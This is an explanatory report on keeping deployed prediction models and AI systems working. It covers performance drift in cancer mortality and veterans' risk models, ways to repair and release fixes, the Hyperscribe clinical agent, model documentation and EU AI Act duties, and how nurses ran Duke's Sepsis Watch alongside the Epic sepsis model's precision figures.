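The 16.5-point fall may partly reflect how the researchers selected patients and appointments. They included only patients who appeared in one period and not the other, and used each patient's first appointment. Patients who first appeared in the later period were more likely to be new to Penn and have little in their records, which may lower the score. When the researchers picked a random appointment for each patient instead, detection fell from 71.5% to 59.8%, or 11.7 points. This is still a large fall, and the lower death rate in the later period (6.4%, down from 7.4%) doesn't explain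 it, because the measure counts only patients who died.

The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. Calibration is how well predicted risks match the observed frequency of deaths, and discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who die above those who survive. A model can still rank patients well when many scores fall and fewer patients exceed a fixed 10% threshold, so a team that monitored only discrimination could have missed the problem.

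Parikh and colleagues traced the lower scores mainly to missing blood tests. The share of appointments with no laboratory results in the previous six months rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, while the share held by video or telephone rose from almost none to 26.4%. In the later period, the average score was 1.5% without recent tests and 14.0% with them. Before the pandemic, having no recent test probably suggested that a patient was doing well, but in 2020 some sick patients stayed away too. Average age, number of other illnesses and average test results hardly changed, so a monitor on those averages would not have raised an alert, but one on the share of missing tests could have detected the change.

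However, missing tests do not seem to be the whole cause. Patients without tests almost never scored as high as 10%, so nearly all the flags must have come from patients with tests. Before the pandemic, the model flagged about 42.5% of those patients. If that rate had held, the extra missing tests would have lowered the overall share of flags only to about 32.3%, which accounts for 2.7 points of the 6.8-point drop. The average score among tested patients also fell, from 16% to 14%. Some of them may have had fewer tests than usual or been less ill, and Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure every aspect of how ill the patients were.

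Scientific American attributes the discovery to a "routine tech checkup". Parikh told the reporter that the tool had failed to prompt doctors hundreds of times. The full analysis appeared in March 2022, well over a year after the period it covers. Measuring detection requires a 180-day wait to learn who died, but the share of patients flagged was available every week. On Data Skeptic's *Haywire Algorithms*, Parikh suggested a quarterly review of models, which could have revealed the drop in flags by the autumn of 2020.

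Penn's response is less clear. In his 2023 talk, Parikh said that the team "had to retrain the model or come up with different thresholds", but he did not specify which. He also said that performance recovered as patients returned to normal care, and the preprint reports that scores had begun to recover by the end of 2020. It is therefore hard to know how much any repair contributed to the recovery.

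Neither lowering the threshold nor retraining the model looks ideal. In the later period, half of the scores for patients without recent blood tests lay between 1.2% and 1.4%, so lowering the threshold from 10% to, say, 8% would have flagged more of the patients with tests and hardly any of those without. Retraining on 2020 data could have corrected the scores of untested patients, but the correction would have gone out of date as people came back for tests. Penn could also have asked clinicians to assess untested patients themselves, which would have worked immediately but taken up their time.

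A national system for US veterans shows why teams should diagnose a performance problem before trying to fix it. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than five million people. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of patients classed as high-risk who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false positives rose by an estimated 18,288. The researchers retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most, but performance declined just as much.

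The reported figures suggest that the share of correct flags fell because admissions and deaths became less common, dropping from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0% over the period. Many of the veterans' services treat the top tenth of scores as high-risk, however many people fall ill. The model found about 48% of the admissions and deaths at both the start and the end of the period. Holding that 48% constant and changing only how common the outcome is lowers the share of correct flags to about 14.4%, almost exactly the observed share. Restoring the model's earlier skill would have changed very little. The operator could have flagged fewer people instead, but would then have missed some who needed help.

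### Choosing a response

An operator has about eight ways to steer a system. The times in the table are approximate and apply when the operator controls the part it wants to change.

| Means | How soon it works | How easy it is to undo | Work it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Minutes to hours, if someone kept that version | Easy | Checking the old version on current data, then repairing the new one |
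| Data fix | Hours to weeks, depending on who owns the feed | Usually easy | Rescoring affected cases and warning other teams that use the feed |
| New threshold | Minutes, once people agree on it | Easy | Agreeing on the trade-off and handling a different number of cases |
| Prompt edit | Minutes to hours | Easy, if someone saved the old prompt | Rerunning test cases, because new wording can change unrelated answers |
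| Output filter | Hours | Harder as filters accumulate | Maintaining each rule and checking what it wrongly blocks |
| Narrower use | The same day | Easy | Staff take over the excluded cases |
| Retraining | Hours to months | By rollback | Collecting labels, testing, and checking thresholds again |
| Withdrawal | The same day | Slow, if staff have built another routine | Staff do the whole task without the system |

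Correcting a setting does not reverse the decisions already made under it. If the lender sets its refusal threshold too low for a week, it can correct the number in a minute, but someone still has to find the rejected applicants and write to them.

Several of these measures work better together, as when the lender suspended automatic refusals while it waited for the old payroll field. A rollback would have been quicker than repairing the feed, but it would not have helped, because the earlier model also expected pay before tax. Rollback helps mainly when the latest release caused the problem. Even so, five of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept an older or simpler model ready, because a poor model was better for them than none.

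Engineers often add filters because retraining is slow. One interviewee's model kept failing to recognise the name of the Egyptian president, which has many spellings. A proper repair meant checking and relabelling the training data, so the engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Another team blocked any chatbot reply that mentioned a time of day, because the model guessed at opening hours. Each filter makes sense when someone adds it, but after a few years a system can contain dozens. One engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model improved, because nobody could be sure what else depended on them.

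Some organisations retrain on a schedule instead of waiting for a fault. The interviewees' schedules ranged from hourly to every few months, and none reported a scientific way of choosing one. One described the choice as "finger to the wind". Another retrained continuously, starting a new run every three or four hours when the last one finished. Frequent retraining protects against gradual drift if the labels arrive quickly, and one organisation paid freelancers to label about 20 cases a day for this purpose. A lender that waits two years for outcomes gains much less. Scheduled retraining can also build a data fault into the model before anyone notices the fault.

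Shutting a model down is sometimes the right choice even before anyone has found the cause of the problem. Navathe and Parikh describe a model that dozens of US hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In spring 2020 it flagged more than twice as many patients as before, although hospital capacity was 35% lower than normal. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since the patients were sicker, but they still threatened to overwhelm staff, and the University of Michigan's health system shut the model down. That decision needs a senior clinician or manager as well as an engineer, because somebody has to judge whether staff can detect sepsis well enough without the model.

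### Testing and releasing the repair

A repair can introduce new faults, so teams test it on saved cases before releasing it. Many of Shankar and colleagues' interviewees kept adding to those cases. At one company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week, and analysts then collected more examples of the same kind. The engineer who ran a chatbot also tested a private copy by insulting it to see whether it would swear back.

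Nine engineers described releasing changes in stages, usually one to four. A stage might be a test server, a small group of customers or a trial in which the new model runs alongside the old one, unseen by users. Software did the retraining, but engineers looked at the results themselves and decided whether to move to the next stage. They often needed someone else's judgement as well. At one company, the product team approved a full release only if significantly more people subscribed, because higher accuracy alone did not prove that the change was worthwhile.

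Small stages limit harm but produce little evidence. Suppose the lender gives a retrained model 100 of its 2,000 weekly applications. The old model refuses 10% of applicants, but a mistake makes the new one refuse 15%. After a week the team should expect about 15 refusals instead of 10, but the old model would refuse 15 or more by chance about one week in 14. After four weeks the team should expect about 60 refusals instead of 40, and the old model would refuse that many by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The lender has to choose between waiting a month and exposing more applicants to the new model sooner.

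Someone also has to keep watching the system after the full release and reset any baseline that the repair has made obsolete. The on-call engineer can check that the original symptom has gone, but someone has to ask loan officers, nurses or customers whether the repair has shifted the problem to other people.

Shankar and colleagues sum up good practice as velocity, visibility and versioning. Velocity means trying and releasing changes quickly, visibility means that everyone involved can see what the system is doing, and versioning means keeping track of every model, dataset, prompt and rule. These aims can conflict. For example, adding filters quickly can restore service but leave more versions to manage later. The researchers based the scheme on their interpretation of the interviews and did not compare deployments that followed it with deployments that didn't, so it is a sensible way to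 describe the work but is untested as a method.

### When a vendor changes the language model

Shankar and colleagues studied engineers who regularly retrained their own models, but many organisations now rent a language model from a vendor, who can update or retire it on a date the vendor chooses. After that date, the operator can't roll back to the old model. Before then, it has to find every place where it uses the model, including any grader that checks another model's answers, and compare the model with a replacement.

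An unchanged prompt may produce longer answers, more refusals or a format that the next program cannot read when it is used with a new model. Filters written for the old model's output may block good answers or miss new mistakes. Averages can hide many of these changes. Suppose the old model passes 450 of 500 saved cases and the new one passes 455. The new model may have fixed 35 old failures but failed 30 cases that the old one got right. Somebody who knows the work has to read those 30, because some failures, such as a wrong refund, are more serious than others, such as a clumsy greeting.

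Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) provide a rare example with results in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. They studied Hyperscribe, an AI agent that turns the audio of a medical visit into structured entries in the patient's electronic health record. Four of the nine authors work for its maker, Canvas Medical. The team had to test each proposed change on 823 saved cases before releasing it. They drew ideas for changes from those tests, clinicians' comments, technical monitoring and records of running costs.

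Clinicians wrote the marking criteria. For each case, two of them separately read the transcript and medical history and compared three to five notes from different versions of the agent. Each chose the best and worst notes and wrote what a good note should contain. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on this over five months. The team then generated ten notes per case with each of seven versions, half using OpenAI's models and half Anthropic's, and software scored the notes against the criteria.

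The first four versions differed in their prompts, output format and way of detecting instructions, yet the median score stayed between 83% and 84%. For the fifth, the team switched to newer vendor models, and the median rose to 94.7%. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models improved the notes more than their own changes to prompts and formats. A vendor's update could also have lowered the scores, and the same test might have caught that. Once the criteria existed, testing another version cost about $3,600 in computing. However, criteria written by comparing the agent's own notes may be poor at catching a kind of error that none of those notes contained. Even after the improvement, a quarter of the scores were about 81% or lower.

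Cost records led to the sixth version, which sent simpler steps to smaller models. This cut the estimated running cost by 20–30% and left the median at 94.8%. Technical monitoring during the experiments showed that 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit an error, mostly because a model returned the wrong format or type of value. Automatic retries brought the share of completed notes to 99.6%, but this figure doesn't measure whether the notes were correct.

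Clinicians using the live system left 107 comments over three months. One clinician reported that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the agent recorded them as her own. Engineers found that a prompt gave only vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote it to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech-to-text provider that was better at telling speakers apart. Such complaints became much rarer, but because the team made both changes, it cannot tell from the comments which one helped.

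Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, and positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues see this as a sign that their process works. It is weak evidence on its own, because the monthly totals are small (107 comments in all) and the trend would look the same if clinicians had stopped bothering to report errors. Some complaints had no single right answer because clinicians disagreed about how much detail a note should contain. The team therefore let users write their own prompts, but each of these can break when the vendor replaces the model.

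## Writing and maintaining the documentation

The lender's payroll fault went unnoticed partly because nobody had written in the data feed's description that income meant pay before tax.

Different readers need different facts about the same system. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies. In one project on healthcare datasets, machine learning experts cared most about what a dataset contained, while healthcare experts focused on the diagnoses and how staff had collected the data. Organisations therefore tend to accumulate several kinds of document.

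| Document | Contents | Usual writer | Main readers | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where a dataset came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, known gaps | Staff who prepare the data | Developers choosing training data | New data or a changed definition |
| Model card | A model's purpose, inputs, test results and limits | The developer's data scientists | Operators and other developers | Retraining |
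| System card | How an AI laboratory tested a model and its safeguards, and the risks it found | The laboratory | Researchers, customers, regulators | A new version, safeguard or tool |
| Model inventory | Every model in use, with its owner, purpose and version | The operator's risk staff | Managers and auditors | A release, a withdrawal or a change of owner |
| Change log | What changed, when, why and who approved it | Engineers | On-call staff and auditors | Any change that nobody enters |
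| Event log | Inputs, outputs, versions and times | Software, once engineers have set it up | Investigators | It doesn't age, but nobody can add a missing field later |
| Incident report | What went wrong, whom it affected and what staff did | The on-call engineer or the operator's staff | Other teams, managers, regulators | New findings about the cause |
| Instructions for use | What the system is for, how accurate it is and how to run it | The developer | Operators and decision-makers | A change in the system or in its use |

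Separate documents suit their readers but are hard to keep consistent. Winecoff and Bogen describe information scattered across code repositories, wikis and slide decks, where nobody is sure which version is authoritative. A single long document avoids that problem, but few people can use all of it. The technical reports for models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 can exceed 50 pages, and their language is too dense for most people outside AI research.

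Some facts are available only if somebody records them at the time. An engineer can inspect a running model and find its inputs, but not the reason a colleague left out the loans from 2020, or the alternatives the team rejected. Winecoff and Bogen found that reconstructing such details afterwards takes a long time and produces errors.

### One line on a model card

Suppose the software company is preparing a model card for version 3 of its credit model, with a line for each input. A data scientist types "monthly income, in pounds", which is the column's name in the training data. A colleague reviewing the draft asks whether that means before or after tax, and what the model receives for someone who is self-employed. The column name doesn't answer either question, so the data scientist spends an afternoon finding out, first by reading the code that built the table and then by phoning the engineer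 who wrote it. The finished line is "Monthly income: pay before tax, in pounds, averaged over three payslips; blank if self-employed."

In the autumn the company retrains the model on take-home pay. A release script copies the old card, updates the version number and date, and inserts the new test results. The script doesn't change the definitions, because people write those by hand. The card for version 4 therefore still has the old definition of income, which is now wrong, even though its date and accuracy figures are correct.

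Having learned from its earlier incident, the lender has its engineer compare the card for version 4 with its own description of the data feed. Both specify pay before tax, so the engineer installs the new version. The model now receives £3,000 for an applicant who takes home £2,400. Incomes therefore arrive too high, whereas in the first incident they arrived too low and good applicants lost out. An applicant whose score should be 8% gets 4%, and the system approves her loan automatically. She has no reason to complain, and the lender's alert doesn't fire because it detects only a rise in the share of applications going to loan officers, which has fallen. The lender may not learn of the mistake until borrowers default, up to two years later.

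If somebody had recorded the definitions with the training data, the company could have had the script compare them with those on the card and halt the release if they differed. Dating each line separately is a safeguard that takes less work. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that documents show when they were last updated, but one date for the whole card would have made this one look more reliable than it was. Letting people write documentation in the tools they already use also helps. In a laboratory study that Winecoff and Bogen discuss, practitioners who had to switch to an external tool made more mistakes and noted fewer ethical concerns.

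The upkeep depends heavily on how often the model changes. One engineer in Shankar and colleagues' study began a new training run every three or four hours, or about 2,200 to 2,900 versions a year. If somebody spent 20 minutes rereading the handwritten lines for each version, one card would take 730 to 970 hours a year, about half a full-time job. A team like that would do better to document the retraining procedure and reread the card only when the procedure or a data definition changes.

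### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will make much of this documentation compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk. Developers will do most of the writing. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Under the amended Act, the documentation duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

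The European Commission's *Article 11*, as amended, requires a developer to draw up *technical documentation* before putting a high-risk system on the market, and to keep it up to date. The documentation has to show that the system complies with the AI Act, clearly enough for national authorities and *notified bodies* (independent organisations that assess products) to check. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce and notified bodies have to accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies just above that size.

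The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which has nine headings:

1. A general description of the system, including its purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and the instructions for use.
2. How the developer built and tested it, including design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
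3. How people monitor and control it, including its accuracy for particular groups and the harms that the developer can foresee.
4. Why the chosen performance measures suit this system.
5. The risk management system.
6. Relevant changes over the system's life.
7. The technical standards applied.
8. The declaration that the system conforms to EU law.
9. The plan for monitoring performance after release.

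In the credit example, the switch to take-home pay would belong under the first, second and sixth headings, so the developer would have to record it in three places and could forget any of them. A technical documentation guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, runs to more than 40 pages and includes a section on tracking changes.

The European Commission's *Article 12* separately requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act specifies what the logs must contain at a minimum, including who verified each result. It has no such list for credit models, so the developer has to decide which events to record. A log of scores and times would not have exposed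 the payroll fault, because an investigator also needed the income figure and its source.

Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The lender's model predicts default over two years, so if the developer deletes the logs after six months, nobody can use them to compare scores with outcomes. The requirement to suit the system's purpose arguably calls for a longer period here, although data protection law may be a reason to delete the logs sooner.

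The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* requires developers to keep the technical documentation, the quality management records, the declaration of conformity and the papers of any notified body for ten years after the system's release. The requirement does not cover event logs, which can be deleted much sooner. Eight years after release, an inspector could therefore read how the developer described the model but might have no record of what it did with a particular application. Developers that are financial institutions keep both the documents and the logs under the rules for financial services.

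The 2026 amendment also affects documents that pass between companies. Under the revised Article 25, when another company takes over the developer's legal role, for example by substantially modifying a system, the original developer generally has to share known limitations, failure modes and enough technical documentation to assess compliance. It is exempt if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The rule could help with a problem that Winecoff and Bogen raise, which is that a team adapting another company's model, unlike one adapting a colleague's, often has nobody to ask about a confusing entry.

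The amount of documentation required for some AI products is still partly undecided. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product safety law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit requirements, including those for documentation and logging.

### How complete the documents are

Public model cards are often incomplete. Winecoff and Bogen cite a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Fewer than 30% of the cards contained evaluation results. Many also omitted the model's limitations, environmental impact or unsuitable uses. Also in 2024, Pepe and colleagues found incorrect licence information in some public documentation, which could lead a company to break licence terms unknowingly.

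Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, so its cards cover students' experiments as well as commercial products, and the 30% figure is weak evidence about a bank's internal files. The figure is also two years old. A more basic limitation is that counting completed sections does not check whether they are true, so the credit model's version 4 card would count as complete.

To measure accuracy, somebody has to compare statements in the documents with the system. This is slow, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. An auditor who checks 50 random statements and finds five false can conclude only that between 3% and 22% of all the statements are false.

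### Who does the work

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of work to make AI systems fair, safe, understandable and accountable. Studies from before 2023 often found no documentation of this work, because people saw little reason to write it and got little reward for doing so. In one field study, Passi and Jackson found that poor records of how a team had prepared its inputs and chosen its metrics left people unsure what the test results meant.

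More recent studies describe designated staff who follow set formats and build internal databases of user-reported failures. Some practitioners now have performance targets that include documentation. Deng and colleagues regard this as a significant change, but they cite two studies for it, so the practice is hardly the norm.

The older problems remain. Standards differ between teams, documents do not connect well with other governance tools, and the text goes out of date when models change quickly. It can also be unclear who owns the work. In the credit example, the software company owns the card and the lender owns the description of the feed, but nobody is responsible for making sure both match the model.

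The trend towards formal documentation is plausible, but interviews may exaggerate it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Companies that have appointed documentation staff are probably more willing to give researchers interviews. Deng and colleagues also found that responsible AI work commonly lacks staff, time and money, and that start-ups find it harder than large companies to get support for it.

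Performance targets could improve the documentation or make it worse, depending on what they measure. A manager who counts finished cards rewards people for filling in boxes, and would have credited someone for the false income line. People have a reason to get their statements right if a colleague checks ten from each card, but the checking takes staff time.

Deng and colleagues call documentation labour-intensive but report no measured hours. In a 2017 survey that Geiger and colleagues cite, contributors to open-source software at a scientific computing conference thought, on average, that they should spend about 20% more time on documentation than they did. This figure measures how much they felt they were neglecting the work, and cannot be converted into hours for a deployed system.

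### Whether documentation improves decisions

Advocates of documentation expect it to do more than help systems pass audits. Winecoff and Bogen identify four ways it might improve how organisations govern AI: it could help later users learn what a system is suitable for, help teams talk to one another, prompt people to think about harm, and make development more careful in general. They acknowledge that direct evidence linking documentation to better outcomes is "limited".

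In Boyd's 2021 laboratory study, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without being asked. Many of those without it recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked. The documentation seems to have helped people notice problems on their own, which is valuable when nobody is there to ask. But both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan.

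Other studies in the review suggest why it might not. When Crisan and colleagues gave a model card to people without technical training, many could not identify the model's basic purpose. Miceli and colleagues observed data workers who understood that racial identity is complicated, but their organisation still recorded race in fixed, mutually exclusive categories because business demands largely determined what went into the documents. Heger and colleagues found that many practitioners only glance at documentation before arranging a meeting with someone who knows the system. A short, accurate page with that person's name and telephone number might serve those readers better than a thorough report.

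Winecoff and Bogen report that organisations rarely prioritise documentation unless a regulator or client asks for it, and Deng and colleagues cite four studies in which documentation became mainly a compliance task. The AI Act could reinforce this tendency, since Article 11 defines good technical documentation by what an authority needs to see. An engineer investigating a fault needs some of the same facts, but in a different order and with much less surrounding detail.

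Even so, documentation does more than satisfy auditors. Passi and Jackson's field study shows that missing records cause confusion in ordinary work, and the lender's analyst could not have diagnosed the payroll fault without learning what data the company had trained its model on. It is still unproven that more documentation, or a particular format, leads to better decisions. An organisation could test this quite cheaply by planting the same fault in a test system for two groups of engineers and giving only one group the documents. It could then compare how long each group takes to find the cause and how often it chooses the right repair.

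### Whether language models can write it

Practitioners often want to automate as much documentation as possible, to save time and to keep it current. Ordinary software can already copy version numbers, dates, input ranges and test results straight from the system, with less risk of error than a person retyping them. Language models can also read code and training records, summarise what changed between two versions, and rewrite a technical description for a loan officer.

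Language models have difficulty documenting facts that are not in the material they are given. Winecoff and Bogen identify the reasons behind design decisions as especially hard to automate, and readers often need those reasons to judge possible harm or hold someone responsible. If asked why the company excluded loans from 2020, a language model may generate a sensible guess, such as that the pandemic made them unrepresentative, but the real reason might be that a supplier lost the files. In the income example, a language model could have compared the two training datasets and shown that average income had fallen by a fifth. Unless something in the files identified the new figure as take-home pay, the model could not have determined whether the definition had changed or the borrowers were poorer.

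People have this weakness too. Under time pressure they copy text from other systems' documents and leave difficult questions blank. Readers can see that a blank answer is missing, but a fluent guess hides the gap from them. If developers use language models to fill in the missing sections of their model cards, the 30% figure from 2024 could rise quickly without the cards becoming more reliable.

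Most of the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed predate current language models, so they are better evidence about which facts go unrecorded than about how well a model can write. In a related case, some of the clinical notes drafted by the Hyperscribe agent still scored poorly after the median score had risen. Hyperscribe's task was easier in one respect than documenting a machine learning system, because most of what belongs in a clinical note comes up during the visit, while the reasons for a design choice may never have been written down.

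Checking a draft takes time as well. Suppose a language model writes a card with 60 statements, of which 57 are correct. The reviewer doesn't know which three are wrong and has to check all 60, which takes three hours at three minutes each. The company can shorten the check by having ordinary software fill in the figures and by requiring the language model to link each remaining statement to a file. The reviewer can then open the file and see whether it supports the statement.

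If no file supports a statement, someone who took part in the decision it describes should check it. That person also has to confirm what each input means, which uses the developer has ruled out, and whether the test data resemble the cases the operator will face. The AI Act already requires the people responsible for test reports to date and sign them. A signature is useful only if the signer has time to read the report and can send it back for correction.

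## Interpreting model outputs in everyday decisions

A nurse can learn from a good model card that about one in five patients with a high sepsis score has sepsis, but she still has to judge whether a particular patient is one of them. To act on a score, staff have to read it correctly, decide whether it fits the case and add what the model had no data on. They also have to persuade any colleague who must agree, tell the person affected and record the reason. Designers can plan some of this work, but staff may have to work out much of it themselves once the system is running.

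### The nurses who ran Sepsis Watch

Staff at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina cancelled 86% of the notifications from an earlier automatic sepsis warning. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the warning popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. When the emergency department introduced a new model, Sepsis Watch, in November 2018, the project team therefore put a nurse between the model and the doctors.

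Every hour, the model estimates from a patient's health record how likely the patient is to meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A tablet app shows each patient as a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, and black for patients who already meet the criteria. A nurse from the rapid response team watches the app from another part of the hospital. She is not allowed to diagnose or treat sepsis herself. For every red or black card, she telephones the senior emergency doctor responsible for the patient. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks the treatment in the app until staff have completed every step.

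Cards turn red when the model's sepsis score exceeds 60%. At that threshold, only 20% of flagged patients had sepsis (the model's *precision*), so anyone who read the score as a 60% chance of sepsis would have greatly overestimated the risk. The colours make that mistake less likely. The scores come without explanations, and the model's developers did not try to add any, partly because experts disagree about what counts as sepsis. Their one-page fact sheet leaves clinicians to weigh each score against everything else they know about the patient.

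The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the project through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, and published a report with Elizabeth Anne Watkins in 2020. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. In both accounts, the nurses did far more than read out a colour.

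The calls reversed the usual chain of command. Nurses had to ring senior doctors, whom they often didn't know, about patients the nurses had never seen. One nurse recalled thinking "Are you kidding me?" on hearing the plan (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). The nurses began reading the patient's full record before they rang, including the complaint, history, test results and emergency staff's notes, although the designers had not specified this step. On the phone, a nurse might mention the patient's cough and the antibiotics already ordered before asking whether the doctor suspected sepsis, to show that she had looked into the case.

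The nurses also learned when to call, grouping patients from the same area of the department into one call and avoiding shift changes. Some began by asking how the doctor was, partly to gauge the doctor's workload. Hao reports that the nurses settled on a single call a day, which seems odd for a model that predicts four hours ahead. Sandhu and colleagues mention no such limit, so practice may have varied.

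The doctors were less enthusiastic than the nurses. One described every call as a disruption. Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later, so the nurse was raising a suspicion the doctor already had. Some feared a lawsuit if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who then got worse.

Doctors sometimes asked why the model had flagged a patient who looked well, and the nurses couldn't say. They could only offer evidence from the record for or against sepsis. That evidence didn't explain the score, since the model might have responded to something else, but it was directly relevant to the patient's care. Sendak and colleagues, who built and evaluated the tool, conclude that clinical decisions need explanation even though a model's outputs don't, and that connecting outputs to decisions takes significant labour.

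The nurses sometimes waited for more information to reach the record before calling about a red card, which used up some of the early warning time. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Duke's team later stopped having nurses call about patients whose doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment, and gave the nurses more room in the app for written comments.

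### Why the researchers call it repair

Elish and Watkins argue in *Repairing Innovation* that a new technology breaks things when it arrives. At Duke, it upset the customs that governed who could question whom and how news of a patient reached a doctor. The scores were of little use until someone repaired these customs. Nurses did most of this repair, and Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* mentions their knowledge of the team's schedules, their attention to doctors' moods and their clinical expertise. The repair created a working relationship between two groups of staff who had barely dealt with each other, rather than restoring the old order.

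Procter and colleagues used the same word for something narrower, how radiologists made sense of unexplained marks on a mammogram. The Duke nurses did that too when they read the records, but they also had to repair relations with colleagues. Much of this is what Strauss called articulation work, but the nurses had the added strain of managing senior people's irritation. Elish and Watkins connect the work's low visibility to status and gender. They argue that people credit the theoretical work of building a model, which is typically elite and masculine, and overlook the daily effort of making it function.

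It is less clear how much the model itself contributed. Hospital managers told the researchers that care had improved dramatically, but the pilot had not yet reported results. Royer (2020), summarising the report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, writes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls had helped by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds, whatever the app displayed. A doctor whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed described becoming more vigilant and half expecting the phone to ring. A trial could separate the model's effect from that of the calls by having nurses at some hospitals make the same calls from a simple checklist. Sandhu and colleagues also acknowledge that four of their 15 interviewees had helped to develop the program and may have made it sound better than it was.

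### What low precision does to the workload

Duke built Sepsis Watch for one hospital. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 843 of those and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in all, so its precision was 12%, and staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study.

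Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is. Let s be the sensitivity, f the share of patients without sepsis whom the model flags by mistake, and r the share of patients who have sepsis:

precision = s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r))

At Michigan, 6.6% of patients had sepsis. The model flagged 33% of them and 17% of the patients without sepsis, so its precision was 12%. If it had caught every case and raised the same number of false alarms, its precision would still have been only 29%. Most patients don't have sepsis, so a 17% error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are cases to find.

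If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each flagged patient, checking all 6,971 takes about 1,160 hours, or 83 minutes for each one who has sepsis. A hospital might well accept that to catch a deadly condition early. But only 183 of the correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so the checks take more than six hours for each patient whom an alert might have helped.

The model's training helps explain why it added so little. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had in effect trained it to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Its inputs also included antibiotics, which a doctor may order because she already suspects an infection. A high score could therefore reflect the doctor's own judgement, much like the Duke calls that followed blood cultures. Someone who doesn't know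 this may treat the score as a second opinion and become more confident than the evidence justifies.

### What later versions and studies found

Results for the first version varied widely between hospitals. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. The Michigan study found 0.63, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests.

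Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, they set the threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

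| Health system | Threshold score | Precision | Flagged patients per true case | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | about 8 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | about 4 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | about 4 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | about 5 | 3.2 hours |

The new version did better than the first everywhere. At the same sensitivity, the first version's precision was between 7% and 14%, or roughly seven to 14 flagged patients per true case. The warning times are also encouraging, though they cover only patients the model flagged correctly.

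A score of 30 is more than twice the alert threshold at Michigan but below the threshold at Emory, so a nurse who moves from one hospital to the other would have to relearn what the score means. A manager who copied another hospital's threshold could give staff too many alerts or miss patients.

The 60% figure also rests on exclusions that favor the model. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

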